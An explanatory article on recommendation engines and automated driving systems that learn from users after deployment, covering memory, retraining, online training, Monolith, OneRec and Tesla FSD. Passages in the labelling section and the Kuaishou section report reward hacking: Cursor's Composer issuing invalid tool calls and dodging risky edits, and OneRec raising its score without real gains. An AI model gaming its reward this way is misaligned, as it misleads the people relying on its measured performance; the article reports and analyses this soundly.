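# Systems that learn from their users after deployment: recommendation engines and cars

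## What it means for a deployed system to learn from its users

A recommendation engine is software that chooses which videos, posts, products or advertisements a person sees. An automated driving function is software that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises it or rides along. Modern versions of both usually contain a machine-learning model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples.

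Once such a product is in use, people respond to it constantly. A viewer watches a video to the end or skips it after two seconds. A driver lets the car carry on or resumes control, which engineers call a takeover. Some companies leave the model as it was at release, while others store these responses and use them to change what the product does next. Methods for doing this differ in what the system stores, which part of it changes, for whom, and how fast.

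### Five kinds of system

A fixed model keeps the same parameters from one release to the next, whatever its users do. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Their developers adjust the weights in large steps before release, partly with human ratings, and then freeze them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, explains that telling a chat model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Two people can still get different answers from a fixed model, because they give it different inputs.

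With user memory, the system stores facts about one user, and the model receives them as input while its parameters stay the same. When Claude appears to remember someone, it is using information from a separate database of earlier chats. Recommendation engines do this on a larger scale. *TransAct* (2023) describes a component at the image-sharing site Pinterest that feeds a user's 100 most recent actions into the ranking model in real time. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer memory at the Russian search company Yandex. A large model condenses a history of up to 8,192 events into a single list of numbers and stores it. When there is an advertising slot to fill, a smaller model combines that list with the newest events. The system refreshes the stored list when the user clicks on an advertisement, and weekly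 for less active users. The memory can therefore be much more recent than the model's parameters, but a stored fact helps only if training has prepared the model to use facts of that sort.

Under periodic retraining, a company trains a new version on logged data and releases it in place of the old one. Pinterest did this twice a week at the time of the TransAct work, starting from scratch each time. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses users' reactions to its Composer model to train the next version in a cycle of about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. This makes Composer an exception among language models, although, as with other models, its weights don't change between releases.

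In online training, the system continuously updates the live model's parameters from the stream of user actions instead of waiting for a new release. ByteDance's Monolith is a well-known published example. The line between online training and very frequent retraining is not sharp, but the practical difference is whether there is a distinct new version to test before users receive it.

Per-user adaptation means that a change affects only the user whose behaviour caused it. Because the term describes only whom a change affects, it overlaps with user memory, the form that requires the least computing resources. A system can also keep a personal set of parameters for each user. Low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable layers to a frozen model, keeps these sets compact; Transformer compares the storage for one to that of a short phone video. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers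 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates in its *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a large language model uses its hardware efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests run through the same weights at once. One person using a full private copy of the model might therefore face a hundredfold loss of efficiency. This calculation is rough, but it helps explain why users usually share learned changes to parameters.

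| Kind of system | What it stores | What changes | For whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing that alters the model | Nothing before the next release | Nobody | Not applicable |
| User memory | Facts about one user | The model's input | That user | Seconds to days |
| Periodic retraining | Logs from many users | The parameters, in a new version | Everyone | Hours to months |
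| Online training | A stream of recent actions | The parameters of the model in service | Everyone | Continuously |
| Per-user adaptation | Facts or parameters tied to one user | The input, or personal parameters | That user | Depends on the mechanism |

### One skip and one takeover

Suppose that on Monday evening a viewer skips a cooking video, and a driver takes over from a car because it has left the fast lane and settled behind a lorry.

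A system with a fixed model does not learn from its users. If someone skips a cooking video, the feed still scores cooking videos as highly the next day. If a driver takes over because the car leaves the fast lane, the car does the same thing the next time it meets similar traffic. The model changes only when the maker releases a new version, which may not take the skip or the takeover into account.

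With user memory, the system records in a viewer's history that she skipped a cooking video, and the model reads that history and ranks cooking videos lower in her feed. A car reads a stored note that its driver likes to stay in the fast lane, and it stays there longer. Tesla has announced a driver memory. Other users' feeds and cars don't change. Deleting the stored entry undoes its effect because the model's parameters never changed.

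With periodic retraining, the answer depends on when the system was last retrained. A feed that retrains every night has a new version by Tuesday. The skip is one of millions of examples used to train it, so the new version ranks cooking videos very slightly lower for viewers who resemble this one. A car maker that retrains every few months has only stored a recording of the takeover by Tuesday. If engineers select that recording for training, and it has any effect alongside the others, the new lane behaviour later reaches the whole fleet in an over-the-air update, which delivers vehicle software wirelessly.

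When a recommendation engine trains online, a viewer's skip may slightly change the shared parameters before the viewer closes the app. The same design in a car is best treated as a thought experiment. One driver's irritation at a slow lorry would slightly change how strangers' cars choose lanes the next morning, without an engineer examining a finished version first.

A system with personal parameters would change them only for this viewer or this driver. But the change could affect more situations than a stored note would. The car might stay in the fast lane on roads where the driver has never taken over, including some where it should leave that lane, and nobody could find the reason by reading a list of preferences.

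### The update cycle

Systems that retrain go through roughly the same steps: serving, logging, labelling, training, checking and releasing. In *Lecture 6* of a course on building machine-learning products, Tobin, Le and Rachakonda (2022) treat this cycle as an outer loop around ordinary training, with a decision to make at each step. As a starting point, they suggest logging everything, drawing a random sample, retraining weekly on the last month's data, and reviewing the result before release.

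A deployed model turns an input into an output, a person reacts, and the system logs the output and the reaction. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs influence the data that will train its successor. For example, a viewer can skip only what the feed has shown her. Nathan Lambert, in his Interconnects essay *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), adds that slower updates strengthen the effect, since a version that stays in service longer influences more of the next training set. The order of items also affects the data, because people pay more attention to the items at the top. Pinterest dealt with this by shuffling the order in a very small share of sessions and testing its models only on data from those sessions.

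Labelling turns a recorded event into an example by attaching a right answer. Engineers cannot log what a person really wanted, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable signal such as clicks or takeovers. Training then pushes the model towards that signal, even where it differs from what the person wanted. Jackson and colleagues give two cases from Composer. At first they discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training therefore never penalised such commands, and the model learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, the reward depended partly on the model's code edits, with no penalty for code it did not write, and the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

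Engineers must choose which data to train a deployed system on. Using a short window of recent logs keeps the model current but risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. This happens because the same parameters serve old and new tasks, so adjusting them for one can worsen performance on the other. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the problem is smaller than it once seemed, since larger models and models with broad earlier training show less of this interference, though they still show some. Engineers can also reduce forgetting with methods such as replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new data. Tobin and colleagues point out that selecting data at random has a related weakness, since it can miss the rare situations where good performance matters most.

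Checking a new version means comparing it with the one in service. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommendation system for users with little history, in which a new version replaces the old one only if it meets two conditions. It must rank items better, and the gap between its predicted click rates and the real ones must not exceed the old version's gap by more than a small tolerance.

Release often begins with an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions and compares outcomes. Pinterest gave TransAct to 1.5% of the visitors to its home feed and the older model to another 1.5%. Saves of recommended images rose by 11% and hidden images fell by 10%. Cursor's test of an updated Composer found smaller differences, with 2.28% more of the model's edits staying in the user's code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Random assignment makes such figures persuasive,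 but people can undermine it. Lambert repeats a second-hand story, which he says may be inaccurate, that Facebook engineers used to stop tests early once the winner seemed obvious. That habit would favour the models the engineers already believed in, and those models would then generate the next round of data.

### What retraining gains and what it can lose

The main benefit claimed for this work is that the system keeps up with change. Distribution shift is a change in the situations a model encounters or in the right response to them. Tobin and colleagues distinguish sudden shifts, such as the start of the pandemic, from gradual changes in taste, seasonal patterns and temporary disturbances. For the car in the example, a new road layout would be a sudden shift. Tobin and colleagues also caution that measuring a shift does not show how it affected the model's performance, and that some shifts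 do no harm.

Pinterest's experiment separates the effect of recent user data from the effect of updated weights. The TransAct model received each user's latest actions throughout, but without retraining, its advantage over the older model shrank over two weeks, so fresh input alone was not enough. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) tested a shorter period, comparing a model left unchanged for an hour with one updated every ten minutes. Without updates, AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a clicked item, above a negative one, was between 0.19% and 2.24% lower, depending on the dataset. The comparison left out the overhead of moving the updates to the servers. The case for frequent updates is good, but how often a model is worth updating varies a great deal from one product to another.

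The main risk is that an update removes a behaviour somebody has already tested. A test result applies only to the version tested. Tobin and colleagues note that every retraining can bring in data that are corrupt, planted by an attacker, or no longer representative of all the cases the model must handle. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, ask how far anyone can trust an earlier evaluation once the model has retrained. They propose separate measures of stability, which is how well the model retains past patterns, and plasticity, which is how fast it adapts to new ones. One update could improve a car's lane choice on motorways but make it worse at merging, and an average score might hide the loss. Language models have mostly yet to face this difficulty, but the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*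 (2025) points out that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning them assume a single unchanging model.

### Memory or new weights

In 2025, a public dispute arose over whether memory could make weight updates unnecessary in language models. In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that companies struggle to get humanlike work out of these models because the models lack basic capabilities, including continual learning. Lambert replied, in the Audible episode *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, that progress on its present course does not depend on it. As Patel presents it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the case for memory is that a long enough context window, the text a model can take in at once, might hold the six months of experience an employee might need to become useful. He answers that stored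 context grows with every session, while learning in the weights compresses experience and so helps the model generalise. Experiments from 2026 partly support each side. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested one mid-sized model on 109 tasks in four software environments. It succeeded on 28.8% without adaptation, on 37.0% with the better of two weight-update methods, on 49.4% with past attempts kept in context, and on 51.6% with both. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a model of similar size. Those that rewrote only the prompt adapted to each new stage quickly, then did worse on later ones. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested the way coding assistants summarise old conversations to save space. After three rounds, the summaries retained 36.8% of the knowledge, compared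 with 80.4% when training moved it into the weights. Context seems the better method to try first when similar tasks follow one another closely, but it seems inadequate on its own when the history is long or the work changes. None of these tests involved a feed or a car, but Pinterest's result supports the same conclusion, since its engineers needed both memory and weight updates.

### Recommenders and cars compared

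A recommendation feed gets responses from its users almost at once and in huge numbers. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system that handles roughly a hundred thousand requests a second, and two weeks of Pinterest's logs supplied three billion training examples. A car produces plenty of sensor data, but drivers take over only occasionally, and the situations that matter most for safety are rare by nature. The maker must also get the recording off the vehicle before it can learn from it.

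Skipped videos and driver takeovers are both ambiguous signals. A viewer may skip a video because she dislikes it, because she has already seen it, or because the phone rang. Averaging over many viewers cancels out the accidents, but not systematic distortions such as the effect of a video's position on the page. A driver may take over because the car made a mistake, because he has changed his mind about the exit, or because he is impatient. His steering afterwards shows what he preferred, which may not be what was safe. It is even harder to interpret a driver not intervening, since he may be content or may not be looking.

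Recommendation engines and cars differ more sharply in the harm a single error can do. One bad recommendation wastes a few seconds, and any serious harm from a feed probably builds up over many recommendations. A wrong lane change can immediately injure someone, including people in other vehicles who never chose to use the system. Tobin and colleagues write that simple periodic retraining can fail when bad predictions have serious consequences, because more frequent updates create more chances to release a bad one. The five-hour update cycle that suits a coding assistant would require very strong checks in a car.

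Experiments are also easier on a feed than in a car. A feed can use exploration, which means showing an option of uncertain value to learn about it, and the user will occasionally get a dull video. A car cannot try a doubtful merge to see what happens. Crashes are so rare that comparing two versions by their crash rates takes an enormous amount of driving, so developers use takeovers as a proxy or rely on simulation. Jackson and colleagues remark that a faithful simulation is much easier to build for coding than for robotics, and that even in coding the person is the hard part to simulate. A driving simulator has to reproduce the road, the vehicle and the reactions of everyone else in traffic.

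## How recommendation engines are retrained on user behaviour

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has published an unusually detailed account of a recommendation engine that trains online. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) explains how the system updates its parameters within minutes of a user's click, and what compromises made this practical. BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance sells to other businesses, runs on the system. The design is four years old, but Kuaishou, a rival Chinese video app, described a similar one in late 2024, so Monolith is still a reasonable guide to how such systems work.

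### Embeddings and dense weights

A recommendation model receives each user and video as an ID number, which carries no information about taste. The model therefore keeps an embedding for each ID, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training moves these coordinates until users are close to the videos they tend to watch. The model also has dense weights, which are the weights in the neural network layers that turn embeddings into a prediction. Each example uses all the dense weights but only the few embeddings for the user and video involved. Embeddings take up most of the space in ByteDance's production models, which are usually several terabytes in size.

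A toy model with two numbers per embedding shows what one click does. Suppose a viewer's embedding is (0.2, 0.5) and a video's is (0.4, 0.1). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results gives a score of 0.13, which the logistic formula converts into a 53.2% chance of a click. If the viewer clicks, training moves each embedding slightly towards the other, in proportion to the model's error. With a step size of 0.1, the viewer's embedding becomes about (0.219, 0.505), the video's becomes (0.409, 0.123), and the predicted chance rises to 53.8%. In a real model, training also adjusts the dense layers.

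This viewer's embedding affects only her own recommendations, so updating it is a per-user adaptation. Her click also updates the video's embedding, which helps determine who else sees the video, so it very slightly changes strangers' feeds. Coordinated accounts try to exploit this effect.

The separation between users is lost if two of them share an embedding. To save memory, many systems use a formula that assigns a huge range of IDs to a smaller table, so some IDs collide, meaning they share a row. Monolith, the system Liu and colleagues built, gives every ID its own row. To test the value of this, they deliberately caused collisions in MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings, at a rate of 7.73% for users and 2.86% for films. The model with collisions ranked films less accurately throughout training. Separate rows use more memory, so Monolith leaves out IDs that have appeared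 only a few times and deletes those that have been inactive for a set period. A new user may therefore have no personal embedding at first, and someone who returns after a long absence may have lost theirs.

### From click to feed

When a viewer opens the app, the serving machines fetch the parameters they need, score the candidates and return a list. They also log the features (the model's inputs) under a key unique to that request. If the viewer clicks, the system logs the action with the same key. Features and actions travel in separate queues and can arrive in any order.

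A program called the joiner matches the two records and writes a training example. It keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones that have no response yet to disk, because a person may buy a product days after seeing it.

Most items shown in a feed get no click, so negative examples would far outnumber positive ones in the training data. Monolith discards a share of the negatives and corrects for this when it makes predictions. Suppose one showing in 100 leads to a click, and the system keeps only a tenth of the non-clicks. The training data then contain one click for every 9.9 non-clicks, so the model would predict a click rate of about 9% instead of 1%. Dividing the predicted odds by ten brings the rate back to 1%.

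A training worker reads the new example straight from the queue, fetches the relevant parameters from the training servers, calculates the adjustments and sends them back. These servers hold a copy of the model separate from the one in service. The examples also go into an archive. When ByteDance's engineers change the model's architecture, they retrain it on this archive in a single pass before online training resumes.

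The adjustments must reach the serving machines, but copying the whole multi-terabyte model every minute would overload the network. Monolith keeps a list of the IDs whose embeddings have changed since the last transfer and sends only those embeddings, every minute or so. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers each come to about 400 megabytes. The dense weights change more slowly, so Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is low.

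A click affects the live embeddings within minutes and the live dense weights by the next day, so the model in service combines fresh embeddings with dense weights that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this mismatch.

### What the trials measured

Liu and colleagues use AUC to compare how well models rank clicked items above unclicked ones. On their scale, guessing gives 50 and perfect ordering gives 100. AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

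The researchers' first trial used seven days of public data from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained a model on the first five days and used the last two to simulate live traffic, split into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. A comparison model stopped learning after the fifth day.

| Approximate interval between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training | Difference |
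|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Updating the model every five hours gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit of updating it every half hour. Shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes raised the score by only 0.02, and the reported margins on those two scores were 0.005 and 0.008. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the shortest they tested in their Criteo trial was 30 minutes, and the benefit was levelling off by then.

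In the second trial, ByteDance compared online and batch training for seven days on an advertising model in production. Online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% each day, with an average of 16%. The best improvement on Criteo, expressed in the same way, was less than 0.5%.

Liu and colleagues do not explain why the two results are so far apart. This may be partly because new advertisements appear constantly in a live system, and a batch-trained model has no embedding for those that arrived after it was trained. The batch model's age would also matter, but they don't give it or say whether anyone retrained it during the week. The advantage of online training did not grow over the seven days, although one might expect it to if the batch model was not retrained.

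The percentages are also hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues give neither the formula nor the underlying scores. If the batch model had an AUC of about 79, as on Criteo, a 16% improvement would bring it to about 92, which would be extraordinary for predicting clicks. But some advertising researchers count only the part of AUC above 50, the score for random guessing. By that convention, a rise from 70 to 73.2 is a 16% improvement. And if Liu and colleagues scored each model on the advertisements it had selected, one model's test may have been harder than the other's.

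They also leave out the share of traffic in the test and whether people clicked or bought more as a result. The Criteo gain is small, but anyone can check it on public data, and it is within the range of losses other engineers measured after leaving models unchanged for an hour. The live test also showed a gain, but its size is hard to interpret without a baseline.

### What a failed server costs

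Monolith saves a full copy of the training parameters only once a day, so a server that fails loses whatever it has learned since the last copy. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent copies, and were surprised to find almost no loss of quality without them. They explain this with an example in which 1,000 servers share the parameters and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one fails every ten days on average. If the system has 15 million daily users, each server holds the embeddings of 15,000 of them. Each failure therefore erases at most a day's learning about 0.1% of users, which averages 0.01% a day.

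The calculation covers users' embeddings and the dense weights, but not the embeddings of videos and advertisements. If these are also spread evenly, each failure erases up to a day of what the system has learned about one in every thousand items, which affects everyone who might see them. An advertisement launched that morning could lose its embedding entirely. The calculation also assumes that servers fail separately, but a power cut could stop many at once. Daily copies look adequate for ordinary breakdowns, and ByteDance's experience supports that, but they might not be enough for a large outage.

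### Purchases that arrive late

Updating a model every minute helps only when people respond within minutes. A click or a skip usually comes that fast, but a purchase may follow the first interaction by hours or even weeks (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*). The delay matters commercially because some advertisers pay only when a user completes an action such as buying.

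A system that trains before all the purchases are complete will label some future buyers as non-buyers. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, call the resulting mismatch a feedback shift. Suppose 1,000 people click on an advertisement, and 30 of them buy that day and 20 buy later. A model trained that evening learns from 30 buyers and 970 apparent non-buyers, so it estimates a purchase rate of 3% instead of 5%. The error is largest for products that people take longest to decide on, so an advertisement for a sofa will look less successful than one for a phone case even if both have the same eventual purchase rate.

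Waiting a month would produce better labels, but the model would be a month out of date. Yasui and Fujita instead train early and weight the examples to correct the balance between buyers and non-buyers. In the case above, suppose older campaigns show that three-fifths of purchases happen on the first day. Each observed buyer then counts as 50/30, or about 1.67, examples, and each apparent non-buyer counts as 950/970, or about 0.98. The weighted totals are 50 and 950, which restores the rate of 5%. Yasui and Fujita found that their method outperformed the existing one both offline and in a live experiment. However, the weights depend on knowing the pattern of delays, and a sale that makes people buy sooner would make them inaccurate.

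When a purchase arrives after the model has been trained, Ding and colleagues estimate how the parameters would have differed with the correct label and adjust them by that amount. They avoid a full retraining by using influence functions, which approximate the effect of a single example on a trained model. Their method predicted purchases better than competing methods on benchmark datasets.

### Items that nobody was shown

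Waiting longer does not produce data on an item that the feed never showed, because the logs contain responses only to what earlier models selected. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes a newer recommendation engine, acknowledges that a model that learns only from the log fits the previous system's choices and cannot exceed that system's limits. Items that start with little exposure may never get the data they need to be shown more often, and different users' feeds may grow more alike.

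Exploration is the direct remedy. Mathematicians study it as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide his coins between the one that has paid best so far and those he has hardly tried. A well-known rule for this, UCB1, gives each option a score that includes a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average result + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of times the system has shown any option, n is the number of times it has shown this one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a feed has shown video A 9,900 times, and viewers finished it 990 times. Its average is 0.10, its bonus is 0.04, and its score is 0.14. The feed has shown video B only 100 times, and viewers finished it eight times. B's average is 0.08, but its bonus is 0.43, so its score is 0.51 and the feed shows B next. If the feed always chose the video with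 the best average, it would never show B again.

If B really is worse and its completion rate stays at 8%, the rule stops favouring it after about 4,700 showings, when its score falls to A's. By then, viewers have completed about 90 fewer videos than if the feed had shown A every time. If B's true rate is 12%, the feed has found a better video that it would otherwise have dropped. A service with millions of videos could not run thousands of trials for each, so it would need a smaller bonus or some way to apply what it learns about one video to similar ones.

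Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the log after responses have been recorded. It weights each response by one divided by its propensity, which is the probability that the feed would show that item to that person. Responses from people who were unlikely to see an item therefore count for more.

A service might have 1,000 users, of whom half love cooking and half don't. Its feed shows a cooking video to each enthusiast with a probability of 0.8 and to each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Of the 400 enthusiasts who see it, 240 finish it, as do five of the 50 others. The logged completion rate is 245 out of 450, or 54%. To estimate the rate if everyone saw the video, the service can divide each group's completions by the probability that its members were shown it. This gives 300 completions for the enthusiasts (240/0.8) and 50 for the others (5/0.1), a total of 350 among 1,000 users,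 or 35%.

The method needs some randomness in the original feed. If the feed had never shown the video to people outside the enthusiasts' group, their propensity would be zero and no weighting could make up for the missing responses. Very small propensities can also distort the estimate. At a propensity of one in 1,000, a single person who left the video running by accident would count as 1,000 completions. Engineers therefore have to randomise some recommendations first, as Pinterest did with its shuffled sessions, even though this can make the feed worse.

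### Kuaishou's newer systems

Most accounts of commercial recommendation engines come from the companies that run them, and those companies choose what to publish. A failed experiment or a harmful update is much less likely to appear in a paper than a successful launch. The published gains are probably real, but they give a more favourable picture than the full set of results would.

Kuaishou has published more about its recommendation engines than most companies. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a model for retrieval, the stage that picks a manageable set of candidates from the whole catalogue. The model trains continuously on new data and sends updated parameters to the live service at intervals of minutes. In live tests, the reported metrics rose by 0.06% to 1.46%. *OneLoc* (2025), which recommends local businesses and services on the same app, also trains on a stream of user logs and periodically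 sends new parameters to the live service.

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual series of retrieval and ranking models with one model that generates recommendations directly. It uses a person's 20 most recent interactions, up to 256 that showed strong interest, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. The signals include how long people watch, and whether they like, dislike, share or comment on a video, follow its creator or visit the creator's profile. The training pipeline processes about 18 billion examples a day. After initial training, OneRec keeps learning online from real-time data, excluding the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play times.

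The log records people's responses only to videos the feed has shown them. To let OneRec learn about other videos, Kuaishou's engineers added a second model that predicts how much a person would like a given video. For 1% of the users in this online training, OneRec generates 512 candidate recommendations, the second model scores them, and training makes OneRec more likely to recommend the ones that score well. But the scores are predictions learned from people's responses to videos that earlier systems showed them, so the method only partly replaces real exploration.

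In one comparison, letting OneRec learn from its own latest suggestions instead of those of a fixed earlier version raised the predicted viewing score by 5.61%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. OneRec's engineers attribute the gap to slight reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

The choice of signal also changed what OneRec learned. When the engineers rewarded only the predicted probability of viewing, one version increased watch time by 3.17% over the old system, compared with 1.62% without the reward. But the number of videos people watched fell by 9.87% with the reward and 4.18% without it. A reward that combined several kinds of response raised both measures slightly. The new system also showed more clips from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's videos. Training on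 clicks and viewing times had not prevented this, so the engineers chose a limit for these clips' share of the feed and lowered the reward for them once they exceeded it. This cut the clips' exposure by 9.59% without reducing watch time.

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic. OneRec alone roughly matched the old system on time spent in the app, but likes fell by 2.00% and follows by 2.88% in the main app. When the second model selected the best of OneRec's suggestions, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite, a separate version, and likes and follows increased too. For someone who spends an hour a day in the main app, 0.54% is about 19 extra seconds. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% as statistically significant, and with 400 million daily users, even small gains are worth money. The gains were much larger in the local services business, where the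 value of sales rose by 21.01% and orders by 17.89%.

These figures compare a new design with an older one. They do not isolate the benefit of continuous training, which ByteDance tried to isolate in its trials. They also do not measure how spending more time in the app affects people's attitudes or habits.

### YouTube and X

YouTube has started to build recommendations on a pre-trained language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) gives each video a short code based on its text, images and sound, so that similar videos have similar codes. The language model then trains on an equal mix of viewing histories and video descriptions. The histories record each video's channel, how much of it the person watched and how long ago. In a final stage, the model learns to produce the codes of videos that people clicked. A handcrafted measure of each click's value determines how often that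 example appears in training.

The design also reduces the need to retrain. Many such codes are based partly on data about which users watch which videos. These data change as videos gain or lose popularity, so engineers have to rebuild the codes frequently, along with every model that uses them. He and colleagues use viewing patterns only to teach the coding model which features of the content matter, so a video's code doesn't have to change with its popularity. YouTube uses the resulting system for both long and short videos, and its engineers report substantial improvements over a heavily optimised earlier model.

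X (2026) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Its ranking model predicts the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

X's documentation for the release of 15 May 2026 does not give the weights, which can change how posts rank even when the code and predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a like is worth 1, a reply 10 and a block −100. Post A has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05. Post B has a 6% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and no chance of a block, so it scores 0.11 and ranks first. If a block is instead worth −20, A's score rises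 to 0.13 and A ranks first.

In 2023 X disclosed that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X withheld such weights "for security reasons" when it published new code in January 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave only a pretence of transparency, since nobody could use it for an audit. Gregor Wiedemann points out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier code directly revealed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. A preference that a neural network picks up in training would be much harder to find by reading the code.

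The May release answered one complaint by including a small working model. According to *Phoenix*, the documentation for the ranking software, this model comes from the same continuous training process as the live one, but X froze it at a single point. The live model is larger and keeps training on real-time data. X reported no measured gain from continuous training. Musk had promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026), but the next update in X's own notes came almost four months after the January release. At that pace, outsiders can run an occasional copy of the model but cannot see the updates between copies or the user behaviour that caused them.

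## How cars are updated from what drivers do

Car makers use the word "learning" for processes that have little in common. A car may adjust a few of its own settings, such as when it changes gear. In what engineers call fleet learning, a maker collects recordings from many cars, trains a new driving model on them centrally and sends it to customers. Or a car may store one driver's preferences and apply them only to that driver.

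Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a useful case because its 2026 releases combined fleet learning with an early form of driver memory. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Tesla announces changes in release notes and in X posts by its engineers and chief executive, Elon Musk. These sources give much less detail about training than the papers from ByteDance and Kuaishou.

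### Adjustments inside one car

Many automatic gearboxes measure how quickly their clutches engage, then adjust the hydraulic pressure as the parts wear. Some also stay in a low gear for longer when the driver has been accelerating hard. An electric car can base its range estimate on recent energy use. With 60 kilowatt-hours left in the battery, the car could travel 400 kilometres at a standard consumption of 150 watt-hours per kilometre. If it has recently used 200 watt-hours per kilometre, because of cold weather or fast driving, the estimate falls to 300 kilometres.

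These programs change a few numbers, following rules and staying within limits that engineers set. They need no retraining or connection to the manufacturer. A mistake usually means a rough gear change or a poor estimate, and it affects only one car.

### From one takeover to a new release

In the earlier example, a driver took over because the car had left the fast lane. For that event to change how other cars drive, the car must first record it and send it to the maker.

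A car cannot send everything it films. Eight cameras that each produced five megabits of video a second would generate 18 gigabytes an hour. Developers therefore program triggers, conditions that make the car save a short recording and send it later. Triggers include a takeover by the driver, hard braking, a collision, or a scene that engineers have asked for, such as debris on a motorway. A Waymo robotaxi in passenger service has nobody in the driver's seat, so its developers need signs of a mistake other than a driver's takeover. The choice of triggers also affects what the next model can learn. If a maker saved recordings only after takeovers, it would collect no examples of errors that drivers missed.

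Developers can also run a candidate model alongside the active one, a method often called shadow mode. The candidate receives the same camera images and calculates what it would do, but it does not control the steering or brakes. The car saves a recording when the candidate's choice differs from that of the active model or the driver. If the candidate would have stayed in the fast lane, engineers have some evidence from real traffic that it would fix this driver's complaint.

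However, a silent test cannot show where the candidate's own decisions would lead, because the active model controls the car. Once the active model has moved the car into the slow lane, the candidate receives images from that lane, so its later choices no longer show how it would have handled the fast one. Small errors can also stay hidden. A candidate that drifted two centimetres to the left every second would cross the lane marking within about a minute if it were driving, but in a silent test the active model keeps the car centred and each error looks negligible. When the two models disagree, engineers still have to judge from the recordings which one was right.

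The next step is labelling. FSD is an end-to-end model, which turns camera images into steering and braking decisions without hand-written rules such as "brake at a red light". According to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026), it learned to drive from 8.3 billion miles of fleet data. The simplest label for such a model is what a human driver did, which in the example would be the driver's path back into the fast lane. Copying drivers can also teach a model bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Later parts of a recording can supply labels for earlier parts. If the car ahead changes lane in the sixth second, software can mark the first five seconds as the lead-up to a lane change without a person watching the video.

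Engineers then train a new version on these examples. Tesla also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The August release notes for FSD 14.3.8, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage and a reduction in "minor tailgating behaviors". A change like the reduction in tailgating reaches every car that installs the version, including cars whose drivers liked following more closely.

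Some of the improvement in a new version comes from sources other than drivers. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" for version 15, in release notes printed in full in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). It attributes this to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images, which it trained on millions of internet videos. The notes also describe a clear case of fleet learning. FSD now chooses routes with a model trained on the route preferences of Tesla's fleet, at first only near the start and end of a trip.

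Before releasing an update, a developer can let the new software drive in simulation, where its mistakes affect what happens next. Engineers might rebuild a scene with a slow lorry and vary the lorry's speed or the traffic behind. But if the simulated drivers always made room, an aggressive lane change would look safe.

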